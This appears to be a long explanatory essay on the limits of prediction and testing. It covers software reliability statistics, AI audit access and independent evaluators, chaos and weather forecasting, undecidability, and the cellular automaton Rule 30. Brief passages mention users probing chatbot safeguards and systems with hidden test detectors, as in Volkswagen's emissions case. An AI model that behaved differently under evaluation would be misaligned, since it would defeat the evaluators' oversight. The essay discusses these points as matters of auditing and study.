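For the most dangerous machines, even perfectly realistic tests take too long. Designers of passenger aircraft have worked to a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Two papers from 1993 examined whether software engineers could establish such reliability without that much testing.

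Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, treated the matter as one of reasonable belief. Suppose an observer starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will survive another *s* hours should be

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand. An observer can draw a much stronger conclusion from the same test only if they were already very confident before it began. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of this confidence, including good engineering practice and experience with similar products. They found that combining these sources helps, but not enough to reach the levels that critical systems require.

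*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, shows how long it would take to test software for very rare failures. If a system just meets a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, a tester should expect to wait ten billion hours for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two would almost never fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program, and Butler and Finelli argued that showing the versions to be independent enough would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to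 avoid.

This is a practical limit. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log three billion hours in a century, but testing this way would put passengers at risk.

A company with a popular chatbot can collect three million trials far more easily than an aircraft maker can, but it has trouble meeting the other assumptions. People keep finding new uses for the chatbot, and a failure is counted only if somebody notices it. Some users are also trying to make it fail. Someone who tries thousands of prompts to get round the safeguards learns from each attempt, like the thief at the lock and unlike a random customer, so an average failure rate offers little protection against them.

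### What opening the box adds

A locksmith who takes the back off the twenty-digit lock can read the code from its parts. Looking inside also removes the obstacle in Moore's second theorem, because anyone who can count the parts can work out an upper limit on the number of states. It can also reveal a counter or a test detector that no reasonable number of trials would have triggered.

People have disagreed about whether outside evaluators of AI systems need access to a model's internals. In 2024, when most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its replies, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. Evaluators who have a neural network's internal numbers can calculate, instead of guessing, which small changes to a prompt would push the network towards a forbidden answer. They can also train the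 network a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed to be gone comes back, and apply methods for interpreting its internal workings. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, training data and internal test results, which evaluators could not reliably recover with any number of prompts.

The main objection is that a company that hands over the numbers that make up its model may lose its most valuable secret or allow dangerous software to spread. Casper and colleagues replied that evaluators could work through a restricted connection or in a secure room, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. These measures would address much of the worry about theft, but the company would still decide who gets access.

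By late 2026, two leading companies had moved some way in this direction. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

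These arrangements bring evaluators closer to the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted. An employee may know that a model failed a test last month, or that the test was badly designed, but an outsider who can only prompt the model is unlikely to find out. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

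## Why can a system with known rules defy prediction?

A locksmith who has read the code from a lock's parts can say exactly which numbers will open it. In 1814 the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined predicting the whole universe in the same way. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) quotes a translation in which he describes an intellect that knows "all forces that set nature in motion" and the position of everything in nature, and can analyse all this information. This intellect could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the smallest atom in a single formula.

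The intellect knows the exact laws and the exact state of everything at one moment, and can do any amount of calculation. The state has to include velocities, because a ball at a given height may be rising or falling. The physicist Jennifer Rittenhouse West therefore describes the intellect as knowing both positions and motions. Laplace also assumed that exact values exist and that the laws always lead from them to a single future. He did not expect anyone to match this intellect. The passage comes from an essay on probability, and people need probability because they know so much less than the intellect does.

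Weather forecasters use simplified versions of the physical laws that a computer can run, and their instruments leave gaps in the measurements of the air. One might naturally expect a nearly perfect forecaster to still make nearly perfect forecasts.

### How small errors grow

In some systems, a small error in the starting values grows steadily. An astronomer who gets the size of the Moon's orbit wrong by a kilometre will misplace the Moon by about ten kilometres after a month and twenty after two. In other systems, small errors multiply instead of adding up. Scientists call this sensitive dependence on starting values, and it is the central feature of chaos.

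Even a one-line rule can defy prediction. One such rule starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by 0.01.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting from 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.840 | 0.538 | 0.994 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.321 | 0.872 |
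| Starting from 0.31 | 0.310 | 0.856 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.034 |

On average, a small gap between the two runs doubles at each step, but it can also shrink, and after three steps the runs are closer together than when they began. Writing *x* as sin²θ shows why the gap doubles on average. The rule then gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

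The prediction horizon, the time after which the error is too large for the forecast to be useful, is roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(*a*/δ).

Here δ is the error in the starting value, *a* is the largest error the forecaster will tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The symbol λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which small errors grow. If errors double at every step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A starting error of one in a million then grows to span the whole range from 0 to 1 after about 20 steps. Making the starting error a million times smaller delays this by only about 20 more steps.

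This formula sets no final limit on prediction. Predicting a thousand steps would require a starting value correct to about 300 decimal places. A computer can easily store such a number, but no instrument can measure a value that precisely. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to about 18 digits.

### A horizon that better measurements cannot move

Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who found chaos in a simple model of air currents in 1963, went further in 1969 and proposed that some flows are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", even though their equations contain no randomness. Within a certain time, two states of such a flow that differ by a small error become as different as two states picked at random, and shrinking the error does not lengthen that time. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out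 in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that this contradicts the horizon formula, under which a smaller error always allows prediction further ahead.

The formula fails because it assumes a single rate of growth. Air moves in swirls, or eddies, of many sizes, and the small ones turn over faster than the large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils them, then spoils eddies twice as large, and so on up to the storms on a weather map. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy of half the size takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. If the largest eddies take a time T₀, the error has spoiled them after

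T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …).

This sum never exceeds 2.7 T₀, however many smaller sizes we add. A forecaster who measured every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would reach about 99 per cent of the maximum forecast horizon. Valadão and colleagues credit this argument to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly.

In a real fluid the sum ends, because below a certain size the fluid's internal friction, its viscosity, smooths the eddies out. For errors smaller than that, the horizon formula applies again, and better measurements would in theory extend the forecast. But with the values that Valadão and colleagues give for ordinary wind, extending it by one more T₀ would mean dividing the error by a number more than 13,000 digits long. Long before that, the error would be smaller than the random motion of molecules, which no forecaster can control. Lorenz's limit therefore holds in principle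 for real air because of physics, although logic alone does not require it.

To imitate a butterfly's flutter, Valadão and colleagues also added a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies to a simplified model of turbulence. Friction shrank the disturbance, sometimes by several powers of ten, before it began to grow. A real butterfly could therefore affect the weather in theory, although its flutter might first become too faint to distinguish from the random motion of molecules.

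Some evidence also comes from real fluids. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) follows pairs of similar moments in the measured speed of a turbulent flow, and finds that the difference within each pair grows in the stages Lorenz expected for errors.

### Testing the weather limit

Meteorologists can't rerun the atmosphere with one small change, so they rerun models, and the result depends on the model. Selz and Craig (2023) compared ICON, which solves physical equations, with Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records. They ran each model five times from 26 June 2021 with slightly different starting values and measured how far the forecasts of high-altitude wind drifted apart over three days.

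The two models behaved much alike when the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors. With differences a thousand times smaller, ICON's forecasts diverged very rapidly in the first hours and slowed to the usual rate after about two days, while Pangu's diverged at nearly the same slow rate as before. By the third day, the spread among Pangu's forecasts, measured as energy, was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu does, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

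Selz and Craig repeated the test with more models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). As they reduced the starting errors, ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Of six machine-learned models, Pangu and Aurora showed no limit. GraphCast showed one at about 15 days, but for the wrong reason. ICON's early errors grew where it was raining, whereas GraphCast's looked like evenly scattered noise, which Selz and Craig traced mainly to rounding on the graphics chips that ran the model. Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their fast error growth altogether when they ran on ordinary processors, so that growth came from the type of chip and not from the atmosphere.

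Models that lack the butterfly effect can still forecast the weather well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both facts to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of those motions on the larger weather without the errors they carry. The researchers tested this with networks for a toy system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced the butterfly effect's explosive error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

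Pangu showed a similar trade-off. It comes in four versions, which forecast the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the toy system, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period and can add a new error at each. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also do not claim that the one-hour version has the real butterfly effect.

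One neural network trained to run the weather backwards stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, while its forward-running counterpart stayed useful for 9.1 days into the future. Physical equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because reversed friction amplifies errors. The network's success suggests that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

Researchers disagree about whether forecasting models should have better physical constraints. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which examines four recent models that forecast probabilities, calls for them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether forecasters would want such constraints if they made forecasts less accurate, but they also worry about how the missing physics affects long climate simulations and forecasts of extreme events.

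### Can a forecast reach thirty days?

Vonich and Hakim obtained 33-day forecasts by fitting GraphCast's starting values to the recorded weather, and these forecasts seem to contradict ICON's limit. They adjusted the starting values for 732 moments, two for every day of 2020, which reduced errors at day ten by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. They argued that such starting values should not exist if tiny errors ruined every forecast after two weeks.

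The adjusted starting values could have made the forecasts match the record without being correct. This is less likely because the adjustable numbers amounted to only 1.6 per cent of those the longest forecasts had to match. But the improvement carried over poorly to another model, Pangu. At day four, the adjusted values cut GraphCast's error by 62 per cent and Pangu's by only 21 per cent, so much of the correction must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

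In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting values unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting values. Doing both reduced it by 80 per cent. A close match with the recorded weather therefore does not show whether the starting values or the model had been wrong.

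Vonich and Hakim then tested changes to the starting values on Pangu as well, and accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. The new starting values alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu's by 21 per cent instead of 14. When they instead allowed GraphCast a separate correction for each day of the forecast, its error fell by 87 per cent, but so much freedom makes fitting to the answer more likely. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts show that the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead than previously thought.

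This removes a reason to doubt the two-week limit without proving that the limit is right. The best evidence for it still comes from theory and from physics-based models such as ICON, which also simplify the atmosphere. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle to forecasting only if errors in the starting values fell to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better measurements will keep improving forecasts.

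### Three bodies and the smallest length

Systems simpler than the atmosphere can also be chaotic, such as three stars or black holes that attract one another by Newton's law of gravity. A few of these three-body systems may be unpredictable in a deeper sense.

Boekholt and colleagues (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated three bodies that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each system forward, then reversed the motion and checked whether the bodies returned to their starting positions. A failure meant that rounding errors had grown large enough to change the outcome. Calculating with more digits reduced the share of runs that failed, but only gradually. Applying this pattern to three massive black holes, they concluded that up to 5 per cent of such systems would need positions more accurate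 than the Planck length to pass the test.

The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) explains that, in some theories that combine gravity with quantum physics, nobody could tell apart two places closer together than this. Yet an uncertainty of one Planck length would grow as wide as the Milky Way after only about 185 doublings.

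If positions have no meaning below the Planck length, then the exact starting state that Laplace assumed his intellect would know does not exist. A follow-up paper, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), therefore calls these systems fundamentally unpredictable. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because physicists have no tested theory of what happens at such lengths, and Newton's law becomes inaccurate when black holes pass close to each other. The simulations do show that under Newton's equations, the outcome can depend on differences smaller than the Planck length.

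Three-body systems defy prediction only from some starting positions. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) examines the possible starting positions and finds regular regions among the chaotic ones at every scale, even below the Planck length. In a regular region, a tiny shift in starting position leaves the outcome unchanged.

### When the rules are slightly wrong

Laplace's intellect also knows the laws exactly, which no forecaster does. Structural model error comes from errors in a model's equations rather than in its starting values. *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this kind of error harms prediction more than chaos alone does. Leonard Smith, one of the coauthors, had raised the problem in 2006.

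In one thought experiment, Laplace's intellect has two apprentices who can calculate without limit but can't measure the starting state exactly. The senior apprentice knows the true laws, so he can run the model from many possible starting states and turn the results into reliable probabilities. The junior apprentice has slightly wrong laws. Running the model many times doesn't help him, because every run uses the same wrong laws, and the resulting probabilities may be precise but badly mistaken.

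Frigg and colleagues use the example of a pond in which the number of fish changes from one period to the next. The junior apprentice uses the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the true rule's result differs by at most 0.005 in a single step. With 0.005 as the error, the horizon formula gives about eight steps before the apprentice's forecast becomes worthless. They conclude that in a nonlinear model, one whose outputs are not simply proportional to its inputs, even the slightest structural error can ruin predictions that people would want to act on. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after a lesser-known relative of the butterfly.

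Frigg, Smith and the climate scientist David Stainforth applied this concern to UKCP09, a set of climate projections that the British government published in 2009. It gave probabilities for changes in temperature and rainfall in squares 25 kilometres across, up to the end of the century. Engineers could use them to decide how large to build a drain or a reservoir.

The projections relied heavily on versions of HadCM3 with different settings. To allow for faults these versions shared, the Met Office compared them with climate models from other centres. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth objected that this treats the other models as stand-ins for the real climate. Modellers use similar science and computers, so their models tend to go wrong in the same places, much as separately written programs do. Comparing the models cannot reveal a mistake they all make. The three concluded that probabilities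 this detailed were not a sound basis for decisions.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin, with several co-authors, replied that there is no hawkmoth effect. They first defended climate projections, which concern long-run averages and depend little on starting values. Later they extended the argument to weather forecasts. In their view, Smith and his colleagues had misunderstood both the mathematics they cited and their own example.

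In mathematics, a model is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. Many complicated models are not structurally stable, but we can infer little from this about how soon a forecast will go wrong, or by how much. For example, a pendulum without friction swings for ever, while one with the slightest friction eventually stops, so the frictionless equation is not structurally stable, but it still predicts the next few swings of a pendulum with very little friction almost perfectly.

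The pond example uses a single pair of rules, chosen to make a point. It shows that a small mistake in a rule can ruin a forecast, but not that small mistakes usually do. Frigg and Smith replied in 2022 that their critics had misconstrued the argument. Weather forecasting supports the critics' view on the general claim, since forecasters gained about three days of lead time over thirty years with models that were wrong throughout.

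The objection to UKCP09 does not depend on a hawkmoth effect, or even on chaos, although the two sides often argued about the objection and the effect together. If every available model has the same fault, the differences between them will understate the error, however smoothly the models behave. Whether that made the 2009 probabilities misleading depends on how large the shared faults were, which the mathematics of small changes cannot establish.

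### When the equations give no answer

Finally, Laplace assumed that the laws always lead to a next state. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, don't always lead to one. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity. Certain quantities in the flow then become infinite at some point in space and time, according to the mathematics magazine Plus.

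In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster relied heavily on AI to prove that this can happen without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Tao (2026) announced both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

At such a singularity, or blow-up, the idealised equations no longer determine what happens next. Someone who knew the starting flow exactly and could calculate without limit would still need a further rule to predict it. This differs from chaos, in which an exact starting value always has an exact future, and from undecidability, in which an answer exists but no general method of computation can find it.

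The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids are made of molecules, so the equations would stop describing the fluid before any speed became infinite. The proofs therefore do not show that water or air can move infinitely fast. "In the real world, there is no singularity," Hassanzadeh told Physics World before the proofs appeared. The proofs establish only that some starting flows lead to a blow-up, not that ordinary rivers or storms come near one.

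Engineers can keep using the equations where experience has shown they work. According to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* (2026), practical applications may be years away, if they come at all. The proofs do not change the two-week limit on weather forecasts, because small errors can spread from one size of eddy to the next even in a flow that never blows up.

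## Are there questions about a known system that no computation can answer?

A computer program meets the conditions that Laplace set for his intellect. Anyone with the source code knows the rules exactly and can copy the starting data without error, and each step determines the next. Yet in 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

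Many programs stop when they finish their work. Others run for ever, such as a program that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to find a method that, for every program and input, correctly determines in a finite time whether the program will stop. Running the program gives us the answer only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop a second later or run for ever.

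### Turing's result

The usual proof assumes that such a method exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose somebody has written the method as a program called Checker. For any program and any input, Checker finishes and correctly displays "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. A programmer can then build Checker into another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text. If Checker displays "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If Checker displays "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
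3. The programmer now runs Contrary with Contrary's own text as the input. If Checker displays "stops", Contrary runs for ever. If Checker displays "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. The proof holds however Checker works and however fast it runs, so a better computer would not help.

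A person can have a program's source code and still not know whether the program will ever stop. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. (This is the physicist Cristopher Moore, not the Edward Moore who studied sealed machines.) The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1990 a student could have written the program in a few lines and understood all of them, but nobody knew whether it would ever stop. Andrew Wiles published a proof of the theorem in 1995, so we now know that it won't. Turing proved that no single method can settle this question for all programs, but it can still be answered for particular programs, as it was here.

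### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. If a property depends only on a program's outputs, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general method can tell from the code which programs have it.

No tool can always determine whether a tax program will ever output a negative bill. Suppose an auditor had such a tool and wanted to know whether some unrelated program stops. The auditor could write a new program that runs the unrelated one with its output hidden, then outputs a bill of minus one pound. The new program outputs a negative bill if and only if the unrelated one stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

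A company therefore cannot truthfully guarantee that its tool will find every fault in every program. But a tool that sometimes displays "don't know" can be correct whenever it gives a definite answer, and such tools are useful. Programmers can also write code that is easy to check, for instance by limiting every loop to a fixed number of rounds, which guarantees that the program stops. Rice's theorem would not have prevented an engineer with Volkswagen's source code from finding the part that detected emissions tests.

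### From programs to physics

These theorems apply to physical systems that can carry out computations. Moore starts with a chaotic system that is simple in one respect. The rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) doubles an angle at each step. If we write the angle in binary as a fraction of a full turn, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left. Chaos makes prediction hard only because nobody knows all the digits. Someone who did could find the angle after a thousand steps by skipping the first thousand digits.

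Moore altered this kind of rule so that each step rewrites a few digits in the middle of the sequence, then moves the sequence left or right depending on what those digits were. This is also how a Turing machine works, an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors could follow such a rule, with the digits of its position serving as the tape. Predicting whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then equivalent to predicting whether a program will ever stop. No general method can do this, even if the starting position is known exactly.

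Nearby paths in these systems typically separate more slowly than in chaotic ones, so undecidability is not just a stronger form of chaos. Moore called the examples "somewhat contrived", though he thought the motion of three bodies under gravity might be equally complex. A bigger obstacle to building such a system is that the particle's position must store a tape of unlimited length. Even an instrument as precise as the best atomic clocks could read only about sixty binary digits of that position.

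Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) showed in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that a question physicists were already asking, whether a material is gapped or gapless, is undecidable. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Physicists often model the material as a square grid of particles that affect their neighbours according to a fixed rule, and ask what happens to the gap as the grid grows without end. The material is gapped if the gap always stays above some fixed size, and gapless if the energies above the lowest one merge into a continuous range. Materials behave very differently in the two cases, and some change phase when the gap closes.

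For every whole number *n*, Cubitt and colleagues constructed a rule for neighbouring particles that makes the material gapped if a certain Turing machine stops on input *n*, and gapless if it does not. The machine is universal, so it can run any program. In the material's lowest-energy state, the particles together hold a record of the machine's entire computation, and reaching the end of the computation adds energy. A single addition would be too small to matter on a large grid, so the rule also forces the particles into a tiling pattern that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. Each square has its own copy of the computation along one edge. If the machine stops, the number of squares large enough for the computation to reach its end grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total energy they add.

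Anyone who could always work out the gap from the rule could therefore solve the halting problem. The result also undermines physicists' common method of calculating the gap for larger and larger grids and extrapolating. Some of these materials look gapless at every size up to a threshold and then suddenly acquire a gap, and no general method can compute the threshold. Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial. They also proved that, for any consistent set of axioms a computer could list, there are particular materials whose gap mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from those axioms. But they could not identify one, and they did not show that any of the famous open problems about gaps is of this kind.

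### A machine that predicts its own world

Every real forecaster is part of the world it forecasts, whereas Laplace's intellect seems to look at the universe from outside. Suppose a prediction machine answers questions by lighting one of two lamps, marked "yes" and "no". If it is asked whether the "no" lamp is about to light, its answer will be wrong whichever lamp lights.

Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that for any device that predicts, observes or remembers, there is at least one yes-or-no question whose answer it can't infer. The theorem considers all the histories the universe could have. In each one, the device has a setup, which includes its data, its program and the question put to it, and it concludes yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does it have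 this value?" in every history that contains that setup.

A computer can be unable to answer a question correctly even when the question doesn't mention the computer. Suppose a computer in a universe without chance or chaos makes a prediction at noon about one o'clock. Each possible state of the universe at noon in which the computer displays "yes" leads to a particular state at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside the set of these later states. The question is only about the state of the universe at one o'clock, but the correct answer is yes exactly when the computer displays "no". The computer would therefore be wrong even if somebody had put the correct answer into its program.

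The proof assumes that the device is part of the universe, that it can reach either conclusion, and that success means a guarantee of being right rather than a good record. It assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the speed of computers. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limits would hold even in a finite universe whose inhabitants had computers more powerful than any Turing machine.

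The theorem has few practical consequences, however. For any single question, some possible device can infer the answer, and a second machine watching the two lamps could report which one lit. Wolpert grants that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want answers to particular questions rather than all of them. The theorem also doesn't rule out forecasts that allow for their own effects. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that such forecasts are impossible, arguing that the theory of adaptive control, which engineers use to design self-adjusting systems, already refutes it.

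### Answers without a shortcut

A computer can answer other questions, but perhaps only slowly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its state after a million steps that is much faster than working through them all.

His main examples are cellular automata, of which the Game of Life is one. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a rule determines the colours of the next row. Each new cell's colour depends on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The table gives two of them, with B for black and W for white.

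| Three cells above | BBB | BBW | BWB | BWW | WBB | WBW | WWB | WWW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New cell, Rule 90 | W | B | W | B | B | W | B | W |
| New cell, Rule 30 | W | W | W | B | B | B | B | W |

The names come from reading black as 1 and white as 0. The last row then becomes 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right is black. From a single black cell, this produces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. If the first row is row 0, the cell *x* places to the right of the centre in row *t* is black exactly when *t* + *x* is even and the number of ways of choosing

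*k* = (*t* + *x*)/2

things from *t* is odd. According to a nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas, that number is odd exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary place where *k* has a 1. For the centre cell of row 1,000,000, *k* is 500,000. In binary, 500,000 has a 1 in the place worth 32,768 and 1,000,000 does not, so the cell is white. About twenty comparisons of digits have replaced a million rows of work.

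Nobody has found a comparable formula for the centre column of Rule 30. The rule is almost as short, but from a single black cell it produces a triangle with regular stripes on one side and apparent disorder on the other. The centre column looks so random that Wolfram's software Mathematica used Rule 30 for many years to generate random integers.

In 2019 Wolfram offered three prizes of $10,000 each for answers to questions about this column. Silicon UK lists the questions as whether the column ever settles into a repeating pattern, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the *n*th cell always takes work at least proportional to *n*. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) wrote that he had wondered about all three for more than 35 years. The last question comes closest to whether Rule 30 is irreducible, but the bound it proposes is lower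 than one might expect, because running the rule directly for *n* rows means updating a number of cells proportional to *n*².

All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*. Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells of the column without finding a pattern, but computing more cells can never prove that no pattern starts later.

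*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if Rule 30 starts with one or more black cells, but only finitely many, no column ever becomes permanently black or permanently white. Under Rule 90, by contrast, starting with two black cells and a white one between them keeps the middle column white for ever. Condrey's proof does not rule out a column that eventually alternates between black and white or repeats a longer pattern.

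Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studied the diagonals parallel to the triangle's edges. Some of these have shortcuts. For example, three tests of the kind that Lucas's theorem allows determine any cell on the eighth diagonal from the right edge. But Nersissian proved that the number of rows a diagonal takes to repeat grows without limit as the diagonals get further from the edge. The 54th repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. Each new row's centre cell lies on a deeper diagonal than the last, so no formula for a single diagonal covers the centre column.

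*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that if coin tosses decide the colours of the first row, every later cell is equally likely to be black or white. This result does not apply when the first row has just one black cell, because nothing is random in that case.

The irreducibility of Rule 30 is therefore still a conjecture. People have looked for a shortcut for decades without finding one, which is some evidence that none exists.

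### Grouping the cells

Forecasters rarely need every detail, so even a truly irreducible system might be predictable in the ways that matter. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on all 256 rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They divided the row into blocks of equal length and gave each block one colour based on its contents. They then looked for a new rule that predicted the block colours exactly, so that grouping the cells and then running the new rule gave the same result as running the original automaton and then grouping the cells.

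Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and Wolfram suspected that most rules like it are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed Rule 128, in which a cell turns black only if all three cells above it are black. Rule 128 is easy to predict because every black patch loses one cell from each end at each step until it vanishes. This grouping works because three black cells in a row in Rule 146 can only have come from five in the row above, and those from seven in the row above that. Large black patches in Rule 146 therefore shrink steadily, however disordered the small ones look.

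*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) gives more examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives a rule with three colours that follows empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking every car.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact rules for blocks in 240 of the 256 cases. Fewer than 240 became predictable, because the new rule is often as complicated as the old one. Rule 110, for example, is a universal computer, so some questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. When they grouped its cells into blocks of six, they reduced the 64 possible patterns only to 63. They also found a completely predictable version of Rule 110, but it tracks only a five-cell pattern that can never appear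 after the first row.

A better example is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. When Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in pairs, they got a four-colour rule in which every block keeps its colour. This simpler rule tracks some long-lasting structures and leaves out the rest of the computation. However, Albert and Culik had left part of their rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a way that helped produce this result.

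They failed with the other 16 rules, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right, black and white, or both swapped. They suspected they had failed only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks, but the 16 include Rule 30, the most famous candidate for irreducibility.

### Where people overstate these limits

Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a computation can in principle determine whether they will ever stop, even when it would take too long in practice. A computer with 100 bits of memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever. Running it for that many steps would show whether it ever stops, but at a billion steps a second this would take about 40 trillion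 years. With 30 bits it would take about a second.

If we set a deadline, we can always find out whether a program will stop by then. To learn whether it will stop within an hour, we can run it for an hour, but a version of Turing's argument shows that no general method can always give the answer much sooner. We already know that many programs will stop. For example, a neural network that does a fixed number of sums for each answer will always finish, though explaining the answer may take far more computing than producing it.

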